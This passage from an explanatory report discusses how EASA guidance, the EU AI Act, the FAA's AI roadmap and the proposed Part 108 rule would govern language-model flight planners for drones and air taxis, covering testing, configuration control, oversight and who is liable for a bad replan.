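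In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its latest guidance for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations with no human user present. The guidance isn't law, but a developer would be unwise to ignore it. According to EASA's 2023 roadmap, the agency had already applied its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular project.

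In the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller gives language models as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with approaches based on logic and stored knowledge. According to the blog article *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the June draft covers language models. The draft would allow off-the-shelf models only where a failure can do limited harm and after a careful evaluation of their performance.

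The central requirement for a planner whose output varies is evidence that it works safely and reliably within a declared range of conditions. One good answer to each test request wouldn't be enough, so the developer would have to repeat the requests, reword them and include unusual cases. EASA also expects configuration control, so the operator must know exactly which version is running. For a language model, that includes the prompt, the tools and the stored documents it can retrieve, because a change to any of them can change the plan. A supplier that updates the model without notice would break this control. After the planner enters service, the operator would also have to watch for declining performance and unexpected behaviour.

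According to EASA, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related task without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

This principle would favour a planner that sends every route through a conventional checker, but the checker must verify the route "fully". FRAMe's checker was independent of the language model but tested neither energy nor other traffic, so it wouldn't meet that requirement.

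### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, good data, clear instructions for users and human oversight. Its article on oversight mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as the students in the flight simulation did.

These requirements apply to aircraft mostly indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so aviation rules on AI have to take the requirements into account. EASA drafts the technical details and presents its proposed specifications as a response to this part of the Act. The arrangement makes sense because aviation already has its own certification and accident investigation, and two separate approvals for the same planner could contradict each other. It also means a developer can't learn from the Act alone what an air-taxi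 planner must do.

The Act's requirement for human oversight is hardest to meet at Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft proposes two solutions. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person, and it would resemble the battery monitor in the earlier example. Delegated oversight can hardly be called human oversight unless people are accountable for the independent system's limits and exercised their oversight before the flight by choosing them.

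### The FAA's roadmap and a model that changes

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for AI in aircraft and related systems but creates no new obligations. It does not cover the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, so it gives little guidance on a tool like SMART.

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays the same in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. A developer can test learned AI before release, but nobody can test each version of a system that changes in use. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations.

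A language model with fixed internal values is learned AI, and the roadmap requires every new version to go through safety assurance again. The FAA describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, but many language models choose their words partly at random. A developer can turn this randomness off, though a slightly different wording of the request may still lead to a different route.

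Memory makes the distinction even less clear. FRAMe can store each new plan and use it in later prompts, so the planner may respond differently from one month to the next even though the language model itself doesn't change. A regulator could reasonably call that learning. Freezing the memory between approved versions, as the researchers did for their test, would avoid the problem.

Showing that a new version of the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 disruptions would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, by the same estimate as for conflicts between aircraft. If each answer takes 26 seconds, one copy of the model would finish in less than a day. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take one copy about two and a half years, though many copies could share the work. Writing the three million realistic disruptions needed for that test would be much harder than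 running them. An operator that relies on a supplier's online model also needs a contract that keeps the approved version available, because suppliers retire old models.

Testing is so important because, according to the roadmap, engineers can't trace each part of a learned AI back to a requirement, as they normally do with a program. The AI's behaviour comes from training and is spread over a large number of numerical weights. Engineers may not even be able to list the ways it can fail. The FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the AI itself, followed by tests of the system and the whole aircraft. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate would have to be certified again before it could carry such AI.

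The amount of proof regulators require depends on the possible harm. US certification sorts failures into five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The FAA wants to start with small drones and functions whose failure is minor, then move towards passenger aircraft as it gains experience. A model that summarises a trip for passengers could come early, while one that chooses their emergency landing site would come near the end.

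### Drone flights beyond the operator's sight

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that ordinary US rules still require an individual waiver for most commercial drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Some approvals name the aircraft, the operator and a pair of sites, which leaves a planner few destinations to choose from. In November 2026, for example, the FAA allowed Skyways to fly from a Shell site in Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

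The proposed Part 108 would replace many of these individual decisions with a general rule. AVweb reported on 3 December that the final text was still under review, so details may change. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), drones would fly at or below 400 feet in areas the FAA has approved for their operator. They could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load but could not carry people, as the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) points out. A pilotless air taxi would therefore need another legal route.

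For higher-risk operations, the proposal requires an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role requires an FAA pilot's certificate. The agency would decide case by case whether one operation may fly several drones at once, so the proposal sets no general ratio of drones to people.

The fact sheet contains no requirement specific to AI, but several general ones would affect a language-model planner:

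- A new route must stay inside the approved area, however good the reason for leaving it.
- The operator must know the airspace restrictions along the intended route. A replan changes that route, so software would have to check the restrictions again.
- The operator must report unplanned landings and malfunctions that take a drone into unauthorised areas.
- Companies that provide automated traffic services must have FAA approval and keep records of software revisions.

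The last point would cover an update to a language model inside a deconfliction service. The fact sheet lists no comparable record for a model in the operator's own planning software, though it does require operators to record each flight's path and landing place. From these records, an investigator could see where a drone went but perhaps not which version of the model planned the route, what data the model had or which plans the software rejected. Recording these items would take little extra work, since the software already has them.

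Some drone operators object that people would have too little control. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups warned that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and couldn't fly the drone by hand. DroneXL's opinion article *FAA forgot drone pilot in Part 108* (2025) proposes an additional category for simple, low-risk flights, with a certificated pilot responsible for each one. Manual control would help an experienced pilot with one drone in trouble, but it would help much less if a bad planner had sent ten drones to the same place. In that case, a coordinator needs a single reliable command that switches all ten to their fallback plans and works without the language model.

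### Who answers for a bad replan

A language model can't be held responsible for what it does. The FAA's roadmap makes this point by telling developers to treat AI as a computer, not a person. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot. As automation takes over tasks, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, unless the law assigns it elsewhere.

A bad replan usually has several causes. Suppose an air taxi diverts to a vertiport without enough charge to get there. The model used an old wind forecast, the operator had set no limit on the age of forecasts, the supervisor approved the plan in four seconds, and the traffic service had listed a closed pad as open. No general rule yet divides responsibility in such a case, but it seems reasonable to look at what each party controlled.

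| Party | What it controls | When it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The choice of planner, its limits, the fallback plans and the number of aircraft per supervisor | It used the planner outside its tested conditions or left the supervisor too little time |
| Supplier of the planner | The design, the tests, the updates and the stated limits | The planner failed within those limits, or the supplier changed it without notice |
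| Supervisor | Approvals and interventions | The supervisor ignored a clear warning and had time to act |
| Traffic authority or data service | Airspace data and, where it provides them, deconfliction and separation | It published wrong data or accepted routes that conflicted |

The operator should probably be held responsible first. It chose to fly, it can refuse an unsuitable planner, and passengers have their contract with it. It can then try to recover the cost from a supplier. If responsibility started with the supervisor, the operator could put an approval button on every plan and blame whoever pressed it. In the example, the supervisor had four seconds for a thirty-second task and had the least control of any party.

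"Supplier" can also mean either the company that trains a general language model or the one that builds a flight planner around it. The planner's builder fits the FAA's idea of a system designer much better, because it decides which tasks the model gets and which checks follow. The model's developer may not know that an aircraft depends on the model. But if the developer promises to keep a version unchanged and then alters it, the developer is at fault.

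A court deciding who pays may reason differently from a regulator deciding who broke a rule. Liability is harder to assign when an AI gives its predictions as probabilities, and the research institute Innaxis expects in a project report that such predictions will lead to new liability models. If a planner gives a 95% chance that a landing pad will be free and the pad is occupied, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong. The fault may lie with the operator for accepting a 5% risk without a second landing place.

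EASA lists responsibility under advanced automation as a question that regulators should ask applicants. Regulators should insist on an answer before the first flight.

### Stricter or lighter requirements

One argument for strict requirements is that passengers and people on the ground can't judge the planner for themselves. Tests so far are small, a supplier can change the product, and experiments suggest that human supervisors will miss some of its errors. Competition also pushes operators towards fewer supervisors per aircraft. Many in the industry share some of this caution. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that aviation professionals surveyed by EASA gave eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds had reservations.

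The argument for lighter requirements is that rules suited to an airliner could stop small trials in which a failure would do little harm. Nobody would then collect the evidence that supporters of stricter rules ask for. The FAA warns against such undue burdens and calls small drones ideal for gaining early experience. Strict rules can also reduce safety if they keep out a system that would have prevented accidents. EASA's draft tries to allow for this, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. A developer could meet an assurance level one step lower if the AI demonstrably makes an operation safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

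Each argument is sound for a different kind of planner. A light procedure with good records seems enough when a language model turns a parcel request into constraints before take-off and its output then goes through a solver and an independent checker. When the model writes new routes for passengers in flight, the strict side is right, and the claim that the operator can always override it shouldn't count as evidence unless the developer has tested operators on bad plans under real deadlines.

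Experience with parcels will only partly show whether a planner is safe for passengers. Regulators would learn a lot from a million safe deliveries about how often it misreads requests, closures and forecasts, but much less about how it handles diversions with people on board, because an air taxi in trouble can't sacrifice its load as a parcel drone can.
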